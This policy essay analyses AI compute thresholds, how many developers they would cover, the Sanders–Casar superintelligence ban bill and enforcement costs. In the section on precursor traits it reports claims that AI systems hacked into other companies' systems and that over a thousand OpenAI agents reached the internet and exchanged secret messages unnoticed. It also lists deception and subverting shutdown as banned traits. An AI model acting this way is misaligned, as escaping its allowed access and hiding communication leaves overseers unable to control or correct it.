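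Later counts are a fairer test of Kumar and Manning's estimates. Epoch AI has listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, so 33 is close to the halfway figure of 34. Epoch AI's list is uncertain because many of its compute figures were inferred from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold.

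The forecast for 10^26 FLOP has less support. Only two models on the list have estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Eight others have no numerical estimate. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a third model above the threshold. According to Epoch AI, it was still the largest known training run in September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, some developer should have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either the trend has slowed, or developers have stopped revealing their largest runs, or both.

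Epoch AI's own forecast, from May 2025, was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median of 24 is close to this, but it is not independent confirmation because both forecasts extrapolate from the same database. The true figure for the end of 2026 may be below both medians, since Radar Digital reported that, by Anthropic's account, most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the lower 10^25 threshold within months.

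### From models to developers

Duties fall on developers, and there are fewer developers than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models, while Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each.

Kumar and Manning's share *s* puts a ceiling on how many developers can work at the very top. If the largest run takes a share *s* of the year's training compute, at most 1/*s* runs of that size can take place. Assuming each developer carries out one, at most 1/*s* developers can train at that scale:

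- If *s* is 0.5, there is room for 2 developers.
- If *s* is 0.15, as in 2022, there is room for 6.
- If *s* is 0.05, there is room for 20.

OpenAI's share of the world's hardware suggests that *s* is now towards the low end. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and about half of that went to research and training. If training released models takes 40% of all AI compute, as Kumar and Manning assume, even a single run that used all of OpenAI's research and training capacity for a year would have an *s* of only 0.13 to 0.19. Real runs use much less than that, so there is probably enough compute for more than ten developers to train at the scale of OpenAI's largest run. This estimate doesn't consider whether that many developers want to train at that scale and can pay for it.

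More developers can cross a threshold set below the largest run. If the threshold is a fraction *f* of that run, at most 1/(*f* × *s*) developers can cross it in a year. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so if *s* were 0.1, at most 50 developers could cross it in a year. The true number would be much smaller, because the leading companies each train several large models, which leaves less compute for everyone else.

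A cruder method applies the ratio on Epoch AI's list, 2.75 models per developer, to the forecast for 2028. That gives about 60 developers above 10^25 FLOP and about 30 above 10^26. These estimates could be too high or too low, because the ratio rises as established companies add models to the running total and falls as lower costs bring in newcomers with a single model. Both figures are well above Belfield's five to ten companies but small enough for a regulator to know every developer by name.

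These counts cover developers who would cross the threshold if doing so stayed legal. If everyone obeyed a prohibition, no developer would cross it, and the forecast would indicate how many companies had to give up plans to do so. The number of companies *able* to cross it is larger. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in ninety days, so about 32,000 of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A cloud company with that many chips could break the rule even if it had never trained a large model, but Kumar and Manning's method would not count it.

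### Developers who modify existing models

Far more people can afford to modify a large model than to train one. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost around $700,000 at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. Once somebody publishes the weights of such a model, thousands of companies could modify it. Kumar and Manning left modifiers out of their forecast and warn that the true number of regulated models could therefore be higher.

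The EU doesn't treat most companies that modify a model as its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a third of 10^25 FLOP as the corresponding threshold for the Act's upper tier. Hardly any company other than a frontier developer would use that much compute to modify a model.

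S. 2938 covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system but doesn't define the phrase. On a broad reading, the bill could cover thousands of companies instead of the dozen it appears to cover. For example, a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weights model above 10^26 FLOP and released the result would have to join the federal programme or pay $1 million a day.

Under a prohibition, the one-third rule would keep the supervised group small, but a modification can add a dangerous ability with far less than a third of the original training compute. Including every modifier would remove the threshold's main advantage, which is that the state does not have to supervise small companies. Lawmakers could avoid choosing between the two by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models above the threshold, since outsiders can modify a closed model only with its owner's cooperation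 or by stealing it.

The number of models can change depending on what counts as one model, while the number of developers stays the same. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because the company made R1 by further training V3. The AI Accountability Lab raises a similar question about two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol. If one is the base of the other, OpenAI may owe only one summary for the pair, even though the lab considers both to pose systemic risks.

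### Fixed and relative thresholds

Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far instead of setting a fixed number of FLOP. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator who looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. With a threshold of about a third of the largest run's compute, the median would be 6 to 8.

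This stability follows almost directly from the method. The top band holds about 2.8/*s* models however much computing the world has. The count would rise if more developers came to share the frontier and *s* fell. The actual number of models within a factor of ten was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in 2020 to 2023, so it at least did not grow steadily.

A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models of the day with a staff of roughly constant size. Staff size is a constraint in Brussels, where the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission amend the figure of 10^25 as algorithms and hardware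 improve.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to contest their classification. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude most of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list, including the French company Mistral. Only Anthropic and xAI have a model with an estimate above that level, though OpenAI and Google might have one among their models without estimates.

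A ban meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger needs a fixed compute threshold, because if 10^26 FLOP is enough to build something catastrophic, it remains enough after a rival has used 10^28. If a country instead banned training runs above a tenth of the largest run to date, and the largest run grew fivefold a year elsewhere, its legal limit would be 125 times higher after three years.

If every country enforced the relative rule, the largest run would stop growing and the threshold would stay constant, as a fixed one would. But a single violation would then raise the legal limit for everyone. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring against the largest *lawful* run or, more simply, by setting a fixed threshold.

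Because training methods improve, a prohibition would have to lower its compute threshold over time to stop at the same capability. Companies ask regulators to raise thresholds to keep supervision proportionate, so the two kinds of rule need to be adjusted in opposite directions. A government could use a fixed or falling threshold to decide what to forbid and a relative one to decide whose models to examine.

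### Covering companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. Such a rule would cover a company once its annual spending on AI research passed a set amount, regardless of how many FLOPs it used to train any one model.

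Regulating companies by their total research budget avoids several of the difficulties above. Officials would not have to decide whether Luna and Sol are one model or two. A company could not escape by dividing its work among many runs just below the compute threshold or by keeping its best model in-house. Spending on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and experiments would count along with pre-training. Counting this other spending has become more important. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow the scaling of pre-training by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a run would produce. A company's total research budget remains informative when progress comes from other sources.

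Coverage by company also fits institutions that supervise a whole industry. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation whose rules legally bind all frontier AI developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and the courts. Someone would still have to define "frontier developer", and a spending test is one way to do so.

The first objections to a spending test concern accounting. A carmaker that develops self-driving software and a social network that improves its advertising both spend heavily on AI research, so a simple spending test would cover them along with OpenAI. If the law counted only spending on general-purpose models, companies would have a reason to label their costs differently or spread them over subsidiaries and partners. California's law already has to add up the revenue of affiliated companies for that reason. Auditors deal with such problems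 in tax law, at some expense and with mixed success.

A fixed spending threshold also becomes more permissive over time, which is the wrong direction for a prohibition. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so a company that stays just under the threshold can buy more FLOP every year and get more capability from each one. A small group that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system would never be covered. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the outcome they want before choosing a threshold, and be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. If the aim is to know what the richest laboratories are doing, research spending is probably the better metric.

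The spending test cannot define the offence, however. No one proposes to make it illegal to spend a billion dollars on AI research as such, so a prohibition based on the test would still need a FLOP limit or a banned capability to specify what those companies may not build. The test would only determine which companies must open their books and admit inspectors. Everyone who spent less would be bound by the same prohibition but unsupervised, including the inventive, low-budget group that the test misses.

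## Whom a ban on superintelligent capability binds

Unlike a spending test, which identifies companies to inspect but leaves the offence undefined, the best-known call for a capability ban names an offence but does not identify whom to inspect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single 30-word sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to debates early this century, when writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving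 AI could quickly outpace human oversight.

The Statement specifies an outcome but not whom to regulate. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and leaves open who would pass the prohibition, whom it would punish and for which acts. A government could pursue the same outcome by closing large data centres, licensing five companies, or making it a crime for anyone to build such a system. The signatories didn't have to choose between these approaches, which probably helps explain how Hinton and Bannon could sign the same text.

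### "No person or entity"

The central prohibition of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is not limited to any industry. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced the text on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. In their summary, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. According to Reason, the introduced text bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a forbidden system, including deploying it inside their own organisation. The data-centre moratorium that Sanders had put before the U.S. Senate in March instead covered people who build facilities or export hardware.

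Each verb brings in more people. "Develop" covers the engineers as well as the company that employs them. "Deploy" includes internal use, so it covers a laboratory that does not release its best model. "Fund" adds investors, lenders and charitable foundations. "Possess" adds anyone who has a copy, even someone who did not make it, pay for it or run it.

A person who violates the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The same penalties would apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the law. The sponsors compare them with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

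Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. In American criminal law, people generally act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who had no idea that a model was dangerous would therefore not be a criminal for having it, but someone who suspected that it was and kept using it might be.

### Two tests for superintelligence

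The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, by how well a system performs and by what it could do to humanity. The wording of the performance test has varied.

| Text | How well the system performs | What it could do to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No such test |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
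| Bill as introduced, according to Stan | Beats humans in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The last row follows Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The difference between matching humans and beating them could decide whether the ban applies to a product already on sale. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI at roughly human level. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the test in the summary, though not necessarily the one in the introduced bill.

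Neither version, as reported, specifies which humans a system should be compared with. A system that translates Portuguese less well than the best human translator may easily beat the median adult at translating between forty languages. The Statement's comparison with "all humans" avoids this problem by setting a much higher threshold.

The second test doesn't depend on breadth, so a system that excelled only at cyberattacks could meet it if that were enough to bring down a government. In a clip published as Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead describes the target as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off. That description would allow an obedient system, however capable, but ban a much weaker one that resisted shutdown.

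For comparison, S. 2938, the federal testing bill, defines superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to the summary on congressdocket.vercel.app. The bill does not prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. According to the text on congress.wiki, it calls for the Secretary of Energy to propose options, including nationalisation, for use if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

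### The six precursor traits

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, Reason reports. A system that displays any one of them is forbidden, with the same four verbs. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

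- the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be subverting shutdown commands. The September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists that ability among those to be banned.

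The sponsors believe that current models already have some of these traits. In their press release for the bill's introduction, which Reason quotes, they write that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The earlier announcement cites acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. In one case it describes, more than a thousand agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw today's frontier AI.

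On a plain reading, that conclusion is hard to avoid for hacking and deception, but it is more debatable for the trait concerning AI research. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in the research. Reason allows that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but adds that "greatly" does not qualify "automate". A defence lawyer would answer that automating "the process" means automating all of it. If automating any small part were enough, the words about great acceleration would be almost redundant, and courts try to avoid such readings. But the lawyer would still have to explain why doubling the pace of AI progress is not a great acceleration.

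The phrase "could lead to" might narrow the list or widen it. A chatbot that bluffs at poker deceives a human, but a court might decide that such bluffing does not lead to superintelligence. Or the court might hold that Congress had already declared deception a precursor, so the prosecutor would not have to prove anything more. If the six listed traits are only examples, the phrase could also extend the ban to unlisted ones, such as a better memory.

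### A FLOP threshold for the pause

The bill would also pause the development of "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure, and the threshold in S. 2938 is ten times higher. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

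These duties largely determine who is supervised. Epoch AI listed 12 developers worldwide with models above 10^25 FLOP, so the department might have to charter a few dozen companies. More actors than that could break the pause, since a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $7 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

None of the accounts of the bill gives a FLOP figure for superintelligence or the precursor traits. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would be exempt from the temporary pause, but the permanent ban would still apply if the model displayed one of the six traits.

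### A laboratory, an investor, an insurer and a hobbyist

The laboratory is the simple case. It develops, possesses and deploys its models, and pays for the work. By the sponsors' account, it can already break the precursor ban, because its models do some of the things the ban lists. If anyone can build superintelligence soon, it is probably a laboratory like this. The laboratory would also be supervised at every stage.

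The ban binds investors through the word "fund". A venture capital firm that buys new shares in a laboratory clearly gives it money. A pension saver whose index fund holds shares in Google's parent company probably does not, since the fund usually bought them from another shareholder and Google received nothing. Investors can break the ban only by backing someone else who breaks it. The reported duties don't require investors to register or file reports, so they would have to judge for themselves whether a laboratory's next model was lawful. Investing after a news report that the laboratory's current model had hacked another company might be enough to count as reckless.

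Suppose an insurance company downloads an open-weights model and runs it on its own servers to sort claims. It possesses the model and deploys it internally. Whether it breaks the law depends on what the model can do. If the model could greatly accelerate AI research, the insurer would have a forbidden system, even if it only used the model to sort claims. The insurer would not need a charter, because it neither builds nor sells AI. The sponsors want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which might include copies in use, but nobody has a list of who holds them. A competitor that used a closed model over the internet would not possess it, because it would have no copy, but it might still count as deploying it.

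A hobbyist who downloads a small model and fine-tunes it on a gaming computer is both possessing and developing a model. This will almost certainly not produce a superintelligence. But a hobbyist who trained the model to lie consistently, or allowed it to rewrite its own code, could meet the literal definition of a precursor trait in a weekend.

| | Bound | Able to break the superintelligence ban today | Able to break the precursor ban today | Supervised |
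|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Yes | Unknown | Yes, by the sponsors' account | Yes |
| Investor | Yes | Only through a laboratory that can | Yes, by funding such a laboratory | No |
| Company running open weights | Yes | Only if a published model qualifies | Yes, if the model displays a trait | Probably not |
| Hobbyist who modifies a model | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes, on a literal reading | No |

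In the United States, the ban would bind some 340 million people and every company. Regulators would supervise a few dozen companies. Between zero and perhaps a dozen actors could build a superintelligence today, but probably millions could break the precursor ban if it is read literally.

### The argument that the breadth is nominal

A defender of the universal wording can reply that the 340 million figure is meaningless, because a prohibition changes the conduct only of people who could do the forbidden thing and might otherwise do it. Nobody can build superintelligence with a gaming computer, and the organisations that come closest have enormous stocks of chips and employ most of the people who know how to use them. Everyone else can comply without changing what they do. On this view, "no person or entity" regulates the same few laboratories as an input rule would, and the universal wording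 is only there to prevent evasion. If the law covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a laboratory's founders could move the project into a new foundation with no revenue.

This seems right about who can *develop* superintelligence today. It assumes that superintelligence takes a great deal of compute. Nobody knows whether it does, but no small group has come close so far.

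The argument is much weaker for a ban on *possessing* superintelligence. If a single laboratory anywhere published the weights of a superintelligent model, anyone with a few dozen suitable chips could run it and anyone with enough disk space could keep a copy. Thousands of people might have a copy within days. The ban would then restrict something that very many people could easily do.

The precursor traits are a bigger problem because they don't depend on a future event. The nominal-breadth argument holds only if what the ban forbids is out of almost everyone's reach, but the sponsors' main evidence for urgency is that existing models already show some of these traits.

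In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, or AI that designs and builds better AI. If such a bill banned the activity, it would apply to everyone but mainly restrict the few organisations with enough compute to build a better frontier model. If it banned any system with the *capacity* to automate AI research, it would also cover the insurer's claims software. Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing Act, which uses the capacity wording.

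In practice, prosecutors would usually leave hobbyists alone, but the US chemical weapons statute shows that this isn't guaranteed. Congress passed it to carry out an arms control treaty, and it forbids anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon, which it defines very broadly. Federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The lover suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, seven years after the charges.

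### Open weights and models that someone could easily modify

According to the sponsors' summary of 3 September, the ban also covers every model that "can easily be modified" into a forbidden one. Without such a clause, a laboratory could stop one step short of a forbidden system and claim to have obeyed the law.

The reach of a clause covering systems that could easily be modified into banned ones depends on who must find the modification easy. The clause restricts open weights, which anyone can retrain, much more than closed models. It could also make a model illegal without anyone changing it. If a company publishes a lawful model in January, and in March a stranger posts a cheap fine-tuning method that gives it one of the forbidden capabilities, everyone who downloaded the model now possesses a system that someone could easily modify into a banned one.

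American gun law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The federal definition of a machine gun includes a weapon that its owner could "readily" restore to automatic fire. Courts have had to decide what "readily" means, and one appeals court applied it to a gun that needed eight hours of work in a properly equipped machine shop. *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle that contained military parts and could fire automatically, though its owner said it had never done so for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun.

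So a possession offence with a vague test of convertibility can work, and requiring proof of knowledge protects innocent owners. The Sanders–Casar bill requires only recklessness. The people who downloaded the model in January would commit no crime until they learned of the new method. After that, any of them who kept the file would risk prosecution, and widespread news coverage could put a very large number of people in that position at once.

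People who have a copy of a banned model could delete the file in seconds. A hobbyist would lose little by doing so, but a company that had built its claims department around the model would need time to replace it. Laws that ban previously lawful objects often give owners time to comply. When the US government reclassified bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, owners had 90 days to destroy or surrender them, though the Supreme Court later struck down the rule for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

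The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. This works for a closed model because its owner can retrain it and switch every customer to the new version on the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. If the publisher is in China, American courts may be able to punish only the Americans who download the model.

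### Vagueness and reach

Two critics responded on the day of the announcement, before the precursor list was public, and their objections apply even to a bill without the list. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called the bill a sweeping ban that rests largely on predictions about what AI might become. ITIF argued that the bill would give up medical and economic benefits while China carried on. The point about China implies that the Act would not bind some of the people most able to violate it, because they live where it would not apply. The sponsors propose to address this through international agreements and export controls. Export controls on chips can hinder a foreign laboratory without its government's agreement, but a capability ban binds the laboratory only if that government adopts it.

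The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a more sympathetic critic, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). But he regards a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI as too broad, and considers the bill naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI. He also fears that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. For instance, an administration that controlled the testing could use a disputed measurement to classify a critic's model as superhuman and an ally's as merely excellent, exposing the critic to a 20-year penalty.

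Reason objects most broadly that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection doesn't seem strong by itself, since the law on plutonium works the same way. The magazine's complaints about drafting are harder to answer. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", which is central to Casar's case, only once and doesn't define it, and the precursor test combines loose words like "could lead to" with a criminal standard of recklessness.

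Some people who would have to live under the law support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the endorsers, but reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

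### The case for a standard that needs judgement

Supporters can argue that the standard has to be vague so that developers can't design around it. For example, a company that reached superintelligence with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have broken the capability ban but not the pause.

Congress made a similar choice about drugs. In the 1980s, chemists were getting around the list of controlled substances by slightly changing the molecules of listed drugs. A 1986 law extended the controls to unlisted chemicals that are "substantially similar" to certain listed drugs in structure and effect, if they are intended for human consumption. Expert witnesses regularly disagree about what is substantially similar, but courts have mostly upheld the law against claims that it is too vague.

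Regulators often make judgements of this kind. They decide whether a medicine is safe and effective, or whether a merger would substantially lessen competition, without a single number that settles the matter. Sanders and Casar would give their department an advisory board of AI experts. Marcus prefers a proposal from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would depend on expert judgement at least as much. Under it, developers could build systems beyond the current frontier only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align and control them. Narrow tools and systems significantly below the frontier would still be allowed.

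The comparison with medicines works well for the laboratories. A drug company asks the regulator for approval before it sells a drug, and a chartered AI developer would likewise submit its plans and wait for an answer. But the insurer and the hobbyist would be outside that process, and would have to guess what a jury might later decide about a model they didn't design and may be unable to test. Aguirre's version largely avoids this problem by leaving them alone while they stay well below the frontier.

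Lawmakers who wanted to keep the ban on possession could instead have the department publish a list of forbidden models and punish unlicensed people only for possessing a listed model. The insurer could then check the list as easily as a pharmacist checks the schedule of controlled drugs. A newly modified model would not be on the list until officials had found and tested it, so its maker would still have to be held to the general standard.

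## What it costs to enforce each kind of prohibition

Holding every insurer and hobbyist to a general standard sounds far more expensive than inspecting a few chip makers and laboratories. The usual case for input rules turns that impression into an argument with three premises:

- Supervision costs more when officials have to supervise more people.
- A universal ban requires officials to supervise everyone.
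- Supervising a chokepoint is enough to stop violations.

Belfield makes a version of this argument and adds that complying would cost the few companies covered a small fraction of what they spend on development.

A prohibition generally costs more to enforce when it covers more actors, but the cost also depends on what the supervisors do. The export licensing division of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 218 employees to review more than 30,000 applications a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an appeal for more funding. That leaves less than two working days of staff time per application. By contrast, an inspector stationed at an AI laboratory would spend the whole year on one company.

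A universal ban can be enforced without supervising everyone, as most criminal law is, including the law on homicide. In the economist Gary Becker's model of law enforcement, set out in his essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the cost of policing depends on how many offences people commit and what share of them end in conviction, not on how many people the law binds.

Society needs to supervise a large population only when many people are able to commit the offence and it must prevent even the first one. A ban on superintelligence does not require this at first, but it might if training became cheap enough for many people to do it.

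Supervising a chokepoint may not be enough if the forbidden activity can move to suppliers, places or methods that the rule does not cover, which is called *displacement*. A rule that requires supervising very few people can still fail, as happened when spam merchants switched banks.

### Adding up the cost

A simple account of what a prohibition costs in a year has four terms:

Total cost = F + (N × c) + B + E

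F is the fixed cost of running the agency, including its lawyers and computer systems. N is the number of organisations under supervision, and c is the yearly cost of inspecting each one. B is the burden on lawful users, such as delays, paperwork and refused orders. E is the expected harm from breaches that nobody catches in time, which is the chance of such a breach multiplied by the damage it would do.

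Two examples with invented numbers show that the comparison can go either way. In both, a successful breach does $10 trillion of damage.

In the first example, only five laboratories can build the forbidden system. The government bans it for everyone and keeps inspectors at those five. The alternative is an input rule that requires 2,000 organisations with large stocks of AI chips to get a licence, although most of these organisations use their chips for harmless work.

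In the second example, training has become much cheaper, and 10,000 organisations could build the system on rented chips. To enforce the ban, the government inspects all 10,000. Under the input rule, it supervises only the 20 cloud companies that rent out enough chips, but the chance of a breach is higher because some developers will find chips elsewhere.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Few can build it: universal ban | Few can build it: input rule | Many can build it: universal ban | Many can build it: input rule |
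|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations supervised (N) | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Cost of supervising each (c) | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Fixed cost (F) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Supervision (N × c) | 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Burden on lawful users (B) | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Yearly chance of an uncaught breach | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| Expected harm (E) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
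| Total | 1,350 | 3,250 | 4,050 | 1,950 |

The universal ban is $1.9 billion cheaper than the input rule when few organisations can build the system and $2.1 billion more expensive when many can. Small changes would eliminate either difference. In the first example, the two rules would cost the same if lawmakers required licences only from the same five laboratories. In the second, the input rule would lose its advantage if displacement raised the yearly chance of a breach to about 3.6 in 10,000.

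The government in the second example could also keep the ban, drop the inspections and rely on tip-offs. That would save $3 billion in supervision and burden. But if it raised the chance of a breach to 5 in 10,000, expected harm would rise by $4 billion.

With damage on this scale, the cost of inspections matters much less than the number of breaches a rule lets through. Each additional 1 in 10,000 chance of a breach per year adds $1 billion a year in expected damage, more than four times the 2026 budget of BIS. For someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller, the burden on lawful users would outweigh nearly everything else. Much of the disagreement about which rule is cheaper therefore comes from disagreement about E.

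### Taxing carbon at the refinery

Climate policy shows how far regulating upstream can reduce the number of actors to supervise. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) found that the United States could tax about 80% of its greenhouse-gas emissions at fewer than 3,000 points. The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles but 146 operating refineries, and its coal came from 1,438 mines. Natural gas came from almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production.

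Adding sources such as cement works could raise coverage to almost 90% at a modest extra cost. Metcalf and Weisbach would widen the tax only until the benefit of covering a little more equalled the extra cost of collecting it, leaving some sources untaxed.

The method works because a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever someone burns it, so the refinery can pay the tax without knowing who buys the petrol. The main exception is oil that nobody burns, such as the oil in asphalt, and the government can give a credit for that.

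A uniform tax or limit on AI chips would be as easy to administer as a carbon tax, but it would fall mostly on lawful users. To exempt them, sellers would have to find out what each customer is doing with the chips. A carbon tax is cheap to collect because no one has to find out how each customer uses the fuel.

A carbon tax that misses a fifth of emissions still reduces the other four-fifths, whereas a prohibition on catastrophic AI systems has to stop nearly every attempt.

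Carbon pricing and AI prohibitions can both push activity abroad. Metcalf and Weisbach worry that factories will move to countries that do not price carbon, and propose taxing imports to compensate. Because customs officers would have difficulty finding out how a foreign factory made its goods, Metcalf and Weisbach suggest assuming average emissions unless the firm proves otherwise. An AI prohibition would be harder to enforce at the border, since people can download a foreign model.

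### What enforcement agencies have to spend

BIS is the closest thing the United States has to an agency for enforcing an input rule, although AI chips are only part of its work. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that it had no long-term workforce plan. For fiscal year 2027, the bureau has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*).

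The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 per post, which presumably pays for equipment, travel and training as well as salaries. At the same rate, ten resident inspectors at each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would cost about $58 million a year. One inspector for every thousand US residents would cost about $165 billion a year. Nobody has proposed the second scheme, but a universal ban would need something like it if enforcement meant supervising everyone.

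The EU AI Office's unit for evaluating models began enforcement with 36 people, about one for each provider that has received an information request. That may be enough to read documents, but it is far too few to place ten inspectors in every laboratory.

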